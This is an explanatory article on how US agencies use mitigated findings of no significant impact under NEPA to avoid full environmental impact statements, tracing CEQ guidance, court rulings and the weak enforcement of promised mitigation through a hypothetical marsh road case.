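# Mitigated findings of no significant impact and unenforced mitigation promises

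## How a promise to reduce harm can replace a full environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), passed in 1969, requires United States federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their actions before they act. If an action will significantly affect the environment, the agency must write a full review, called an environmental impact statement (EIS). Otherwise, it can write a shorter environmental assessment (EA) and issue a finding of no significant impact (FONSI). An agency can issue a mitigated FONSI when a project might do significant harm as proposed, but the agency commits to mitigation (measures that avoid, reduce, repair or make up for the harm) and concludes that the remaining effect will not be significant. The agency then does not write an EIS, even though most of the measures its conclusion depends on do not exist yet when it signs the FONSI.

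The law covers far more than the government's own construction projects. When a county or a private company needs a federal permit, the permitting agency's decision falls under NEPA, even if the permit concerns a minor part of the project. Bagley (2026) gives a common example in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*. A developer who wants to put fill material into a wetland needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers (the Corps), and the permit triggers the review.

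### A duty to study harm, with no duty to prevent it

The current text of the U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) requires an EIS to cover the action's reasonably foreseeable effects, its unavoidable adverse effects, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. The EIS must also weigh short-term uses against long-term productivity and identify any irreversible commitment of federal resources. Before finishing it, the agency must obtain comments from other federal agencies with relevant expertise. These are all duties to investigate and disclose. As Bagley notes, NEPA does not oblige an agency to mitigate the harm or choose the least damaging option.

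The leading case is *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989. The Forest Service had written an environmental impact statement for a ski resort at Sandy Butte, in Washington State, and had decided to permit a version with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at once. The valley was critical winter range for the state's largest migratory deer herd. Washington's game department thought the project could cut the herd by more than half, while the Forest Service put the possible loss at 15 percent. Most of the expected damage would come from private development around the resort, on land the Forest Service did not control, so obvious remedies such as zoning were up to the county and the state. A federal appeals court held that the Forest Service had to develop the necessary mitigation measures before granting the permit.

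The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that once the agency had properly identified and evaluated the harm, it could lawfully have approved the resort even if the project would destroy the entire mule deer herd, because NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." An EIS does have to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, since nobody can judge how serious an effect is without knowing how easily it could be remedied. But the agency need not adopt a complete mitigation plan or obtain assurances that third parties will carry out their assigned measures.

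This has limited bearing on mitigated FONSIs, because in Methow Valley the Forest Service had written an EIS. The public could read about the risk to the deer, including the state's more alarming estimate, even if the county never rezoned any land. With a mitigated FONSI, the agency skips the EIS because of the promised measures. If they fail, the agency has allowed a significant effect without the study that the statute requires. So although the law imposes no general duty to mitigate, an agency that chooses this route can still depend on mitigation for its compliance.

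Courts have since given agencies more room to decide what goes into a full review. In May 2025, the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges owe agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an EIS (Waters, 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*). That case also concerned an EIS that the agency had prepared.

### From assessment to finding

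Most federal actions do not require an environmental assessment (EA). Agencies keep lists of categorical exclusions, which are types of action that normally have no significant effect, and a listed action ordinarily needs no further study. For other actions, the statute requires an environmental impact statement (EIS) if a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable. If the agency foresees no such effect, or does not know whether the effect would be significant, it prepares an EA.

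The EA is a "concise public document" that sets out the agency's reasons for one of two conclusions: a FONSI, which ends the review, or a determination that the project needs an EIS after all. In making that judgment the agency may use any reliable data. It has to commission new research only where the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost and delay are not unreasonable. An agency can therefore predict that a measure will work on the strength of what others already know about similar measures, and that knowledge may be thin. (These rules may change: the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in September, has a section on how agencies determine the level of review.)

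Mitigation can enter this sequence before the agency judges significance or partway through. A project's designers may build it in from the start, as when a construction plan includes standard practices to control storm-water runoff and dust. The agency then assesses the project with those measures included. Alternatively, the agency may find an effect in the EA that could be significant, add a measure to address it, and judge the effect again with the measure in place. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that oversees NEPA, recognizes both routes in its 2011 guidance, *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring*.

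When an agency adds a measure during review, the environmental assessment will usually describe the harm that prompted it. When the measure was part of the design from the start, the assessment may describe only the project with the measure included, and the finding of no significant impact may not be called "mitigated", even though it depends on the measure just as heavily. Agencies also sometimes adopt measures to improve a project whose effects would not have been significant anyway. If one of those measures fails, the finding still holds.

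### Five kinds of mitigation and two kinds of monitoring

CEQ's regulations, as the U.S. Supreme Court quoted them in 1989, divided mitigation into five kinds. The ski resort supplies an example of each, though the Forest Service did not sort its measures under these headings:

- Avoiding an effect by leaving out an action or part of it. The Forest Service proposed to keep new service roads away from water sources and from the cover where deer give birth.
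- Minimizing an effect by limiting the size or degree of the action. It proposed to restrict travel on selected roads in June, the fawning season.
- Rectifying an effect by repairing or restoring what the project damaged. The resort's master plan was to require prompt replanting of all disturbed ground.
- Reducing an effect over time through preservation and maintenance while the project operates. The permit obliged the operator to prevent soil erosion by following an approved control plan.
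- Compensating for an effect by providing a substitute. The Forest Service suggested that a wildlife agency might need to take over certain tracts of land essential to migrating deer.

Types of mitigation differ a good deal in how much can go wrong. Once a road is built, anyone with a map can confirm whether it avoids fawning cover. More can go wrong with compensatory mitigation, which, in the sense most relevant to wetlands, means restoring, creating, enhancing or preserving habitat to make up for habitat that a project destroys. Someone has to find the land, secure it and often establish an ecosystem there, and the original habitat may be long gone by the time they finish.

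Checking any of these measures takes two kinds of monitoring. Implementation monitoring establishes whether someone carried out the promised measure, and effectiveness monitoring establishes whether it had the predicted effect. For the June road restrictions, implementation monitoring would mean going out to see whether the gates were shut. Effectiveness monitoring would mean counting fawns, because they could decline even if the gates were shut every June. The count would be of little use unless somebody had also counted the fawns before the resort opened. Most participants in CEQ's *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a study of the law's first 25 years, thought that agencies should monitor actual impacts once a project begins.

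### What an agency saves by avoiding an EIS

Time is the most visible saving. CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 final EISs, leaving out supplements and some other special cases. For those issued in 2024, the median time from public notice to final document was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. No comparable government-wide figures exist for EAs. The Department of Transportation's EAs took 9.6 months on average, but that counts only EAs both started and finished between 2021 and 2023, which excludes the slowest ones. Forest Service records allow a more even comparison. In testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee, Pleune reported medians of 1.2 years for an EA and 2.8 years for an EIS.

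The documents also differ in length. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* cites a CEQ report from the first Trump administration that put the median final EIS at 447 pages. Amendments in 2023 capped an EIS at 150 pages, or 300 for actions of extraordinary complexity, and an EA at 75, not counting citations and appendices. They also set deadlines of two years for an EIS and one year for an EA, which agencies can extend. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), an analysis of energy projects, associates the page caps with a modest drop in the length of EISs.

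Figures on how often agencies use each route are rough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) that government-wide data on most NEPA reviews were not readily available. GAO cited a CEQ estimate that about 95 percent of reviews are categorical exclusions, less than 5 percent are EAs and less than 1 percent are EISs. The Clean Air Task Force put categorical exclusions at 91 percent among energy-related actions. Agencies do not routinely count their EAs, so there is no way to tell how many end in a mitigated FONSI.

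The gap between the two medians probably overstates the time any single project saves. Projects that get an EIS tend to be larger (the Clean Air Task Force found this pattern among solar projects), and a project whose impacts mitigation could bring below the threshold of significance might well have had one of the quicker EISs. Bagley also argues that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from the defensive steps that agencies and developers take in case they lose in court. An EA does not remove that risk. Even so, the chance to save a year or more gives developers an obvious reason to offer mitigation and agencies an obvious reason to accept it.

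The public loses procedural guarantees when a mitigation promise replaces an EIS. The statute requires an agency to request public comment at the start of an EIS and consult expert agencies before completing it, but requires neither step for an EA.

### A road across a marsh

In a hypothetical example, a county wants to build a two-lane road across a marsh on an earth embankment. The embankment would bury five acres of wetland, so the county applies to the Army Corps of Engineers for a permit, and the Corps prepares an environmental assessment (EA).

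The embankment will bury five acres, but the Corps's hydrologists predict that it will do more harm by acting as a dam. Over several years, they expect 120 acres on the far side to dry out and the birds that nest there to leave. The Corps judges this effect significant, and on those facts the road needs an EIS.

The county then offers two measures. It will lay ten culverts, which are pipes that let water pass under the road, and it will turn ten acres of drained farmland back into marsh to replace the five acres it buries. The culverts minimize an effect and the new marsh compensates for one. The hydrologists run their predictions again with the culverts in place and find that water levels on the far side will hardly change. The Corps concludes that the remaining effects are not significant, signs a mitigated FONSI and issues the permit. (Had the county's engineers drawn the culverts into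 their first plans, the EA might have contained only the second prediction, and a reader might never have learned about the 120 acres.)

At this point there are no culverts, and the farmland is still farmland. The finding is a forecast, and four things have to happen if it is to come true and anyone is to be able to rely on it:

1. The measures become binding. The permit requires ten culverts of a stated width at a stated height, and it requires the new marsh by a stated date. If the promise appears only in the EA, the county may be free to drop it when money runs short.
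2. Someone checks. An inspector visits during construction, while a missing culvert is still cheap to add, and somebody goes on measuring water levels for years afterwards.
3. The county builds what it promised. That means all ten culverts, at the right height, and a field that actually goes back under water.
4. The measures work. Water flows through the pipes, silt does not choke them, and marsh plants take hold in the old field.

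The finding is true only if the measures are built and work. A conscientious county might install every culvert without a permit condition or an inspector. But binding terms and checks matter because they make construction more likely, and because without a check nobody learns whether the finding was true.

Suppose each of the four steps in this chain succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did. All four then succeed in 0.9⁴ of cases, or about 66 percent. The nine-in-ten figure is made up, but the arithmetic is a reason for caution about evidence that covers only one step. A permit can have excellent conditions, and the county can still build the road with six culverts instead of ten. And because a marsh can take years to dry out, an inspector who counts ten culverts in the first summer has confirmed that the county built them but still knows very little about whether the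 120 acres will stay wet.

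## What the law requires once the promise is made

In the marsh road example, the Corps signed its mitigated FONSI before anyone had laid a culvert. The rules on what must happen after signing have changed several times since 1981, and they require less of agencies now than they did two years ago. As of December 2026, no government-wide rule sets out how an agency should make a mitigation promise binding or check on it. The promise gets its legal force mostly from the permit, and the agency that issued the permit holds most of the power to enforce it.

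### CEQ's first answer was no

In its memo *Forty Most Asked Questions*, CEQ (1981) said that an agency generally could not skip the EIS when an EA found significant effects that mitigation might reduce (Question 40). The agency could count a mitigation measure only if a statute or regulation imposed it or if it had been part of the original proposal. CEQ's example was a small hydroelectric dam whose developer had committed from the outset to build fish ladders, keep enough water flowing downstream and replace lost habitat. If someone first suggested the measure during the EA, the agency should continue with the EIS and present both the project and the measure to the public.

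So the county in the marsh example could have avoided an EIS by including ten culverts in its first plans, but not by offering them after the Corps predicted that 120 acres would dry out. The timing of a measure has little to do with whether it will work. Still, the rule protected the public's chance to read about the 120 acres and comment on the remedy. It also led to a Record of Decision, the formal document that closes an EIS, in which the agency could make the measures enforceable.

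The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected CEQ's position a year later, in *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson* (1982). A mining company, ASARCO, wanted to drill exploratory holes for copper and silver in a Montana wilderness where a few grizzly bears lived. The Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the drilling, combined with other activity in the area, would probably jeopardize the bears. It proposed limiting the drilling season and helicopter flights, and closing roads to give the bears undisturbed habitat elsewhere. The Forest Service adopted these measures and wrote no EIS, and the court upheld its decision. The court held that an agency needs no EIS if specific measures, added before the project starts, completely compensate for any possible harm, because the modified project then never crosses the threshold of significance. It regarded the Forty Questions as an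 informal statement, not a regulation, and did not find them persuasive.

Other courts also accepted mitigated FONSIs. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) announced in its annual report for 1987–88 that it would issue new guidance, but took more than twenty years to do so. Meanwhile, agencies increasingly used mitigated FONSIs. CEQ later cited a 2003 meeting of practitioners at which several panelists complained that agencies rarely identified who was responsible for monitoring mitigation, and that those responsible were hard to hold to account.

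### What CEQ asked of agencies in 2011

In January 2011, CEQ reversed its position and issued guidance approving mitigated FONSIs, provided that the review produced enforceable measures. Much of the guidance explains what that condition requires.

An agency should not rely on a measure unless it has the legal authority to carry it out or make someone else do so. NEPA does not supply that authority, so it has to come from another law, such as the Clean Water Act for a Corps wetland permit, or from a state or local regulator that can enforce the measure itself. The agency should then make the permit, grant or other approval conditional on the mitigation. According to a training transcript from the Bureau of Land Management's *Planning/NEPA Forum*, CEQ's regulations already required agencies to write such conditions for mitigation adopted through an EIS, and the 2011 guidance extended the expectation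 to EAs.

CEQ recognized that an agency cannot promise mitigation funds from future budgets, but it wanted agencies to commit to seeking them. An agency that could foresee a shortfall should disclose the possibility and assess what would happen without the mitigation. It could then go ahead with the project even if the funds never came, unless a mitigated FONSI depended on the mitigation. If an agency had not disclosed a possible shortfall and the money ran out, it should stop the project until it found the money or assessed the consequences.

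CEQ also wanted agencies to describe measures in terms of measurable performance standards or expected results, with a start date and a duration. A promise to keep water levels on the two sides of the road within four inches of each other for ten years would meet this standard, and an inspector could check it. A promise to "maintain adequate drainage" would be too vague.

CEQ was less firm about monitoring. Its regulations at the time allowed agencies to monitor any decision and advised them to do so in "important cases". CEQ's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011) reports that one commenter on the draft asked what "important" meant. CEQ declined to define the word, leaving the choice to professional judgment and listing factors to weigh, including human health, protected species, public controversy and the intensity of the expected effects. But it called monitoring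 essential in important cases where a FONSI depends on the mitigation. It is unclear whether every such FONSI counts as important. There is a good argument that it should, since the mitigation is the agency's whole reason for not writing an EIS, but an agency could read the guidance to mean that a small road needs no monitoring.

When an agency did monitor, CEQ wanted it to check both whether the mitigation was carried out and whether it worked, starting from data the agency had collected before construction. The permit holder could do the monitoring, but the lead agency remained ultimately responsible. CEQ also encouraged agencies to publish the results, a suggestion that Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) specifically praised.

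The guidance was weakest on what agencies should do when mitigation fails. CEQ acknowledged that the failure of a measure behind a mitigated FONSI "calls into question the basis for the FONSI". But some commenters had argued that CEQ had no legal basis for making agencies restart their reviews, and CEQ said it was not requiring them to. If the agency still had a decision to make about the project, it should consider a supplemental review and try to fix the problem. Otherwise, a supplement might not be appropriate, and the agency should apply what it had learned to later reviews. CEQ suggested that agencies prepare for failures by analyzing backup measures in advance. For the marsh, that might mean deciding before construction that the county would add five more culverts if water levels diverged by more than a foot.

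A footnote to the guidance stated that it was not a rule and was not legally enforceable. An agency could ignore the advice on funding and monitoring without breaking any law, though a court might still find the agency's FONSI poorly supported.

### Rules that came and went, 2020 to 2026

CEQ put part of this advice into binding regulations in July 2020. They required a mitigated FONSI to state the agency's authority for the mitigation, the enforceable measures it relied on, and any monitoring or enforcement provisions that applied, but they still did not require the agency to monitor anything.

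CEQ's regulations that took effect on July 1, 2024 went further. An agency that relied on mitigation to reach a FONSI had to prepare and publish a monitoring and compliance plan. The plan had to describe the measures, name the parties responsible for carrying them out and monitoring them, and give a timetable. It also had to explain how the measures would be funded, how the agency would judge compliance, and what would happen if someone did not comply. This was the closest the federal government has come to a general duty to check that mitigation is carried out. However, CEQ specified that new information from monitoring would not by itself require an agency to supplement its review.

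The duty lasted about nine months at most. In November 2024 the D.C. appeals court stated, in a case about tourist flights over national parks, that CEQ had no power to issue binding regulations, although its decision did not depend on the point. On February 3, 2025, a federal district court in North Dakota struck down the 2024 rule on the same ground, but an appeals court later vacated that ruling because the dispute had become moot. By then, President Trump had revoked the 1977 executive order that directed CEQ to write regulations. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), an interim rule of February 25, removed them all as of April 11. CEQ made the removal final in January 2026.

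An EA often takes nearly a year or longer, so few agencies can have started and finished a mitigated FONSI under the 2024 rule. The rule will therefore provide little evidence about whether a general monitoring duty changes what happens in practice.

CEQ then withdrew 18 guidance memos, dating from 1976 to 2024, on June 29, 2026. According to the notice, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026), CEQ will consider whether to update and reissue any of them. The 2011 mitigation guidance was probably one of the 18, though CEQ's web page for the memo marks it as withdrawn without giving a date. CEQ has also withdrawn the Forty Questions, so its original objection to mitigated FONSIs and its later conditions for them are no longer official policy.

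That leaves each agency's own procedures. According to a Harvard Law School timeline, the departments of the Interior, Energy, Defense, Transportation, Agriculture and Commerce, along with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, published new versions in mid-2025. Several withdrew most or all of their NEPA regulations and now work from guidance they describe as nonbinding. Others issued new regulations. Courts hold agencies to their own regulations but usually not to nonbinding guidance.

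CEQ had urged agencies to use its 2020 rule as a starting point. An agency that adopts the 2020 wording has to name the enforceable measures behind a mitigated FONSI but does not have to publish a plan for monitoring them. Agencies are still changing their procedures. Guillén (2026), in *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*, reported that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed what it called "minor changes" to its own in June 2026. The Department of Homeland Security published a draft on November 18. Greene (2026), in *DHS NEPA Procedures*, notes that the department expects to use categorical exclusions more often.

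In April 2026, CEQ replaced its guidance on those exclusions. Under the old guidance, an agency that based a new exclusion on past reviews had to check by monitoring that the predictions in those reviews had come true. Harvard Law School reports that agencies can now use the past reviews as evidence without that step. An agency could therefore issue mitigated FONSIs for a series of similar projects, never find out whether the measures worked, and then cite those FONSIs to exempt the whole category. The new guidance also lets an agency modify an action so that it still qualifies for an exclusion. *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, compares this to a mitigated FONSI. If the practice becomes common, some mitigation promises will not appear even in an EA.

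### Two stricter models

The US Army's former NEPA regulations, which CEQ cited as an example in an appendix to the 2011 guidance, show how a federal rule can be firmer. Any measure that an Army unit adopted to reach a FONSI was legally binding on it. The regulations stated that "unless money is actually budgeted and manpower assigned, the mitigation does not exist." A project could not proceed until the Army had either fully funded its mitigation or gone back and addressed the lack of funding in its environmental analysis. If the unit did not carry out the measures and significant harm became likely as a result, it had to announce and prepare an EIS.

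The regulations also covered measures that were carried out but did not work. They called for a baseline study, a comparison site to isolate the effect of the mitigation, and a report on whether the original predictions were accurate. If a measure essential to the FONSI proved ineffective, they again pointed to the need for an EIS.

Some commenters reasonably objected that the Army was a poor example for other agencies because its rule concerned projects it would carry out itself. The Army controls its own budget and can stop its own construction crews, but when the Corps issues a permit, it depends on a county or a developer to spend the money. The Army rule did not cover the Corps's permits, even though the Corps is part of the Army. The Department of Defense overhauled its NEPA rules in 2025, so the Army rule may no longer be in force.

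California offers a model that reaches private developers. Its California Environmental Quality Act covers decisions by state and local agencies. Unlike NEPA, the Act makes mitigation mandatory when a project may have a significant impact, according to guidance for planners from Caltrans, the state's transportation department. California's equivalent of the mitigated FONSI is called a mitigated negative declaration.

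When a California agency approves a project on that basis, section 21081.6 of the Public Resources Code requires it to adopt a program to report on or monitor the measures. The legislature added this duty in 1988. The agency must design the program to ensure compliance while the project goes ahead, and it must make the measures fully enforceable through permit conditions, agreements or other means. In *Federation of Hillside and Canyon Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2000), a state appeals court explained that these requirements are meant to ensure that measures are carried out rather than adopted and then neglected.

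The statute clearly calls for monitoring whether the measures are carried out, but it does not expressly require anyone to test whether they had the predicted effect. The Army rule was stronger on that point.

### How courts judge the promise when an agency makes it

NEPA doesn't provide for lawsuits, so people who challenge a FONSI sue the federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agency decisions. As Waters explains, the court decides whether the agency acted arbitrarily, for instance by ignoring an issue it had to consider, and not whether the project is a good idea. Since *Cabinet Mountains*, the parties have mostly argued about how much evidence an agency needs that the mitigation will be enough.

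In *Wetlands Action Network v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed a permit for Playa Vista, a large development near the Ballona wetlands in Los Angeles. The developer wanted to fill about 16 acres of wetland and promised to build a freshwater wetland system of about 51 acres. The Corps issued a mitigated FONSI, which a district judge invalidated. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that mitigation need not compensate completely for the harm, a looser test than the one in *Cabinet Mountains*, and that the agency need not settle every detail. But the measures had to be "developed to a reasonable degree" and supported by analysis, not just listed. The Corps had met that standard with a mitigation plan and permit conditions that covered the performance and monitoring of the new wetlands.

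The same court reached the opposite result a year later in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Babbitt*. The National Park Service had decided to let more cruise ships into Glacier Bay, Alaska, starting with a 30 percent increase and rising to as much as 72 percent. In its EA, the Park Service identified risks to humpback whales, sea lions and other wildlife, and said repeatedly that the size of those risks was unknown. It relied on measures such as restricting vessels in waters that whales used, and on a program to research the effects. The court ordered an EIS. It found almost no data showing that the measures would offset the harm, and it objected that the Park Service planned to increase the traffic first and study the consequences afterwards.

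*O'Reilly v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2007) involved a housing subdivision in St. Tammany Parish, Louisiana, that would destroy nearly 40 acres of wetland. The Corps's EA listed potentially significant effects and then remedies, including permit conditions and off-site compensation for the lost wetland. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, held the FONSI arbitrary because the Corps had not explained how the remedies would bring those effects below significance. But it overturned the part of the lower court's order that required an EIS and gave the Corps another chance to justify the finding.

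Under the Ninth and Fifth Circuit decisions, an agency is more likely to win if it has some evidence connecting each remedy to a particular harm. The Corps in the marsh example would probably do well, because its hydrologists reran their predictions with the culverts in place. But these cases all concern the agency's reasoning on the day it signed, and a court normally looks only at the record the agency had then. The court can therefore accept a carefully documented promise that the developer later ignores, or reject a sincere but thinly documented one that the developer later keeps.

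### What *Seven County* changes

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had written a long EIS, but opponents argued that it should also have studied the effects of more oil drilling at one end and more refining at the other. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and reaffirmed that courts should defer to agencies. According to Harvard Law School, it held that NEPA does not require agencies to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one before them.

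The Court did not overrule the decisions on mitigated FONSIs, and its deference arguably should not extend to those findings. The railway's opponents wanted a better EIS, whereas someone who challenges a mitigated FONSI objects that the agency wrote none. Whether the statute requires an EIS looks more like a legal question than a choice about level of detail. But the answer depends on a prediction that the culverts will keep the marsh wet, and the Court told judges to respect that kind of technical judgment. The 2025 ruling on SpaceX's Starship launches in Texas is an early test of how judges treat such a finding.

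If courts do extend the deference, cases like *Babbitt* and *O'Reilly* will become harder to win, since both were decided on a judge's view that the agency had too little evidence. Opponents may also gain less when they win, because the Supreme Court added that a flaw in an EIS does not necessarily require a court to cancel the project's approval, at least if there is no reason to think the agency would have decided differently.

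The limit on separate projects can also affect whether an agency promises mitigation at all. Under CEQ's September 2025 guidance, agencies need not consider effects that third parties would initiate or that lie outside the agencies' authority. In Methow Valley, most of the danger to the deer came from private building around the ski resort. An agency that left such building out of its analysis might find no significant effect, and would then have no need to promise mitigation for it. In *What's Left of NEPA?*, Farber (2026) regards the law as dramatically weakened over the past three years.

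*Seven County* does not affect permit conditions, which are enforceable under other statutes. Those conditions now matter more to a mitigation promise than NEPA does.

### If nobody carries out the measure

Suppose the county lays six culverts instead of the promised ten, the marsh begins to dry, and the Corps does nothing. A neighbor who has watched birds there for years wants the other four installed. This case tests whether much can be done about a broken mitigation promise once an agency has approved the project.

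She has probably suffered the kind of personal injury that federal courts require of anyone who sues. *Noe v. Metropolitan Atlanta Rapid Transit Authority* (1981) is an obstacle to suing the county for breaking the promise in the EA. In that case, a resident near the construction of Atlanta's subway complained that the noise exceeded the level predicted in the EIS. The Fifth Circuit dismissed her case because NEPA gives private citizens no right to enforce the contents of an environmental review. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't help against the county either, since it only allows suits against federal agencies.

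She could sue the Corps over the original FONSI. The deadline is generally six years, so she may be in time. But the court will ask whether the Corps had good reason to expect ten working culverts when it signed, so it usually won't matter that the county laid only six.

She could instead ask a court to make the Corps act, though *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) makes this difficult. The federal Bureau of Land Management had stated in a land use plan that it would monitor off-road vehicles in part of Utah, and environmental groups sued, arguing that it had not done so properly. A unanimous Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. A plan's statement about what the agency will do does not ordinarily create such a requirement. A promise in a mitigated FONSI is open to the same objection, unless the challenger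 can find a regulation that makes it a duty. The Army's rule did so by requiring a discrete act, the preparation of an EIS, when mitigation failed. The 2024 requirement to publish a monitoring plan also created an enforceable duty. When agencies replace rules like these with nonbinding guidance, they also remove a duty that a citizen could have asked a court to enforce.

She could next seek supplemental review. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a case about a partly built dam, the Supreme Court held that agencies must revisit a completed EIS if significant new information emerges while major federal action remains. A dried-out marsh would surely count as significant information, but she would have trouble showing that federal action remained. In the Utah case, the Court found that the Bureau had finished its action when it approved the plan, so it had nothing left to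 supplement. The same would probably be true once the Corps had issued its permit and the county had finished the road. The neighbor would have a stronger case if the county needed another federal decision, such as a permit for a second phase. For projects with licenses that expire, renewal may be the natural time to revisit the earlier review, although the law on this is unsettled. Waters describes a case, argued in October 2026, about whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit in Guam requires NEPA review at all.

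The permit provides much stronger enforcement tools, but mainly to the government. If it requires ten culverts, the county violated the Clean Water Act by installing six. The Corps can order the county to comply and can suspend or revoke the permit, and the government can seek penalties in court. A 2008 rule from the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency also requires performance standards and at least five years of monitoring for the new marsh that the county promised in place of the five acres it buried. The withdrawal of CEQ's rules did not affect these powers, because they do not depend on NEPA. However, the permit's wording matters. If a condition called only for "appropriate drainage", the Corps would have to argue about whether six culverts were appropriate.

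The neighbor cannot easily make the Corps use these powers. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Clean Water Act allows some citizen suits against polluters, but in *Atchafalaya Basinkeeper v. Chustz* (2012) the Fifth Circuit held that citizens cannot use them to enforce the conditions of the Corps's fill permits, a ruling that binds federal courts only in the circuit's three states. She might do better under the Endangered Species Act if a protected bird nests in the marsh. A developer who harms a protected species may be shielded from liability only if it follows stated conditions, and the act lets citizens sue violators directly.

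People outside the government can therefore generally do little when a mitigation promise is broken, but the agency that issued the permit can penalize the permit holder. When a federal agency builds something itself, there is no permit holder to penalize, and outsiders have fewer ways around the obstacles in *Norton*.

A bill before Congress could also weaken federal permits. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate by two Republicans and two Democrats, includes a title on "project certainty." In an October memo, David Bookbinder argues that this title would permanently fix the terms of a project's federal permits, so that no agency could make them more protective, and would make it virtually impossible for the government to enforce even the existing terms. The bill would also cut the time to challenge a NEPA decision from six years to 150 days. Bookbinder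 is not much troubled by this deadline, since people who have followed a review can decide within five months whether to sue. It would matter more to a project's neighbor, who may see no damage until long after the deadline.

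## Arguments for and against relying on promised mitigation

It may seem odd that agencies can rely on a mitigation promise when outsiders can do little if it is broken. The usual defence is that NEPA would let the Corps approve the marsh road without any culverts after a full EIS, whereas the county must at least offer culverts to get a mitigated FONSI.

### The EIS as a penalty worth avoiding

Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, gave this defence a theoretical basis, arguing that the EIS has become, by accident, a "penalty default". A penalty default is a rule so unwelcome that people bargain around it and, in doing so, disclose or do something useful. In the stock example, an English case of 1854, a mill stood idle because a carrier was late with a new crankshaft. The court refused the miller his lost profits because the carrier had not known they were at stake. A miller who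 expects that rule has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand. Likewise, an agency that wants to avoid writing an EIS has a reason to look for serious harm early and change the project until no significant effect remains.

The incentive is useful because it encourages changes before construction. Participants in CEQ's 1997 study complained that NEPA reviews often start after planners have settled the main choices, and adding a culvert to the drawings is usually cheaper than digging up a finished road. CEQ also thought that agencies' growing use of EAs often benefited the environment overall.

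Karkkainen doubted the value of the EIS itself. Any prediction made before construction is inexact and open to dispute, and agencies that fear a lawsuit tend to write a longer EIS, which makes it expensive without making it informative. If so, the public loses less than the statute suggests when an agency skips one.

*Proposed Revisions to Improve and Modernize CEQ's NEPA Regulations* (Wood, 2019), written by a senior Corps lawyer in a personal capacity, describes a case in which improving a project led to more review. In Wood's account, the Corps finished an EIS for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1971 and then asked a board of university scientists how to improve the design. It adopted many of their suggestions and concluded that the changes would do considerable good and no significant harm. In 1981 the Fifth Circuit held that significant benefits also require an EIS, and it ordered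 a halt to construction until the Corps had written a supplement. Wood thinks such a rule discourages agencies from improving their designs. His account is the losing side's, and the Corps itself judged the effects of its changes, but it is plausible that agencies will do less of whatever triggers a burdensome procedure.

### Forty measures for an old pipeline

*Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI* (Rawlins 2007) examines in detail a Texas case that illustrates most of the objections. A company called Longhorn wanted to use a crude-oil pipeline more than 50 years old to carry gasoline, jet fuel and diesel in the opposite direction and at higher pressure. Most of the old pipe was a type known for unreliable seams. In November 2000 the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal Office of Pipeline Safety issued a FONSI that relied on 40 mitigation measures, including testing, repairs,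 leak detection and emergency planning, but most of the old pipe stayed in the ground.

The agencies had little evidence for their forecast. The EA's estimate of how often the improved pipeline would leak came from a curve drawn through three points. One came from the old pipeline's record, and the other two were hypothetical scores for the best and worst possible pipelines. The summary put the chance of a death along any given 2,500-foot stretch at 0.00036 percent, but according to an appendix, such calculations were not the main basis for the findings because of the uncertainties. Stating the risk per 2,500-foot stretch also made it look smaller. For the whole line, the EA estimated a 0.5 percent chance of at least one death from a flash fire and an 8 percent chance of contaminating a recreational stream at least once.

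The agencies gave alternatives little attention. They defined the project's purpose as letting Longhorn compete through its existing pipeline, which ruled out most other options by definition. They dismissed rerouting without detailed analysis and considered new pipe only briefly, although the trial judge later thought it would have been reasonable to require new pipe in populated areas and near drinking water. Longhorn and the government negotiated the mitigation plan in private, through 21 versions. The agencies did hold public hearings, and the Fifth Circuit considered the EA as good as an EIS, but residents had no part in the negotiations over which measures Longhorn could afford.

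Rawlins also objects to the idea that a FONSI is a *finding*. Justice Department lawyers had told the two agencies that they could defend either an EIS or a FONSI in court, and that choosing between them was a policy decision. Officials can approve a project after an EIS while openly saying that it may do significant harm but is worth it. To approve it with a FONSI, they must call the remaining risk insignificant, which makes a judgment about acceptable risk look like a scientific result.

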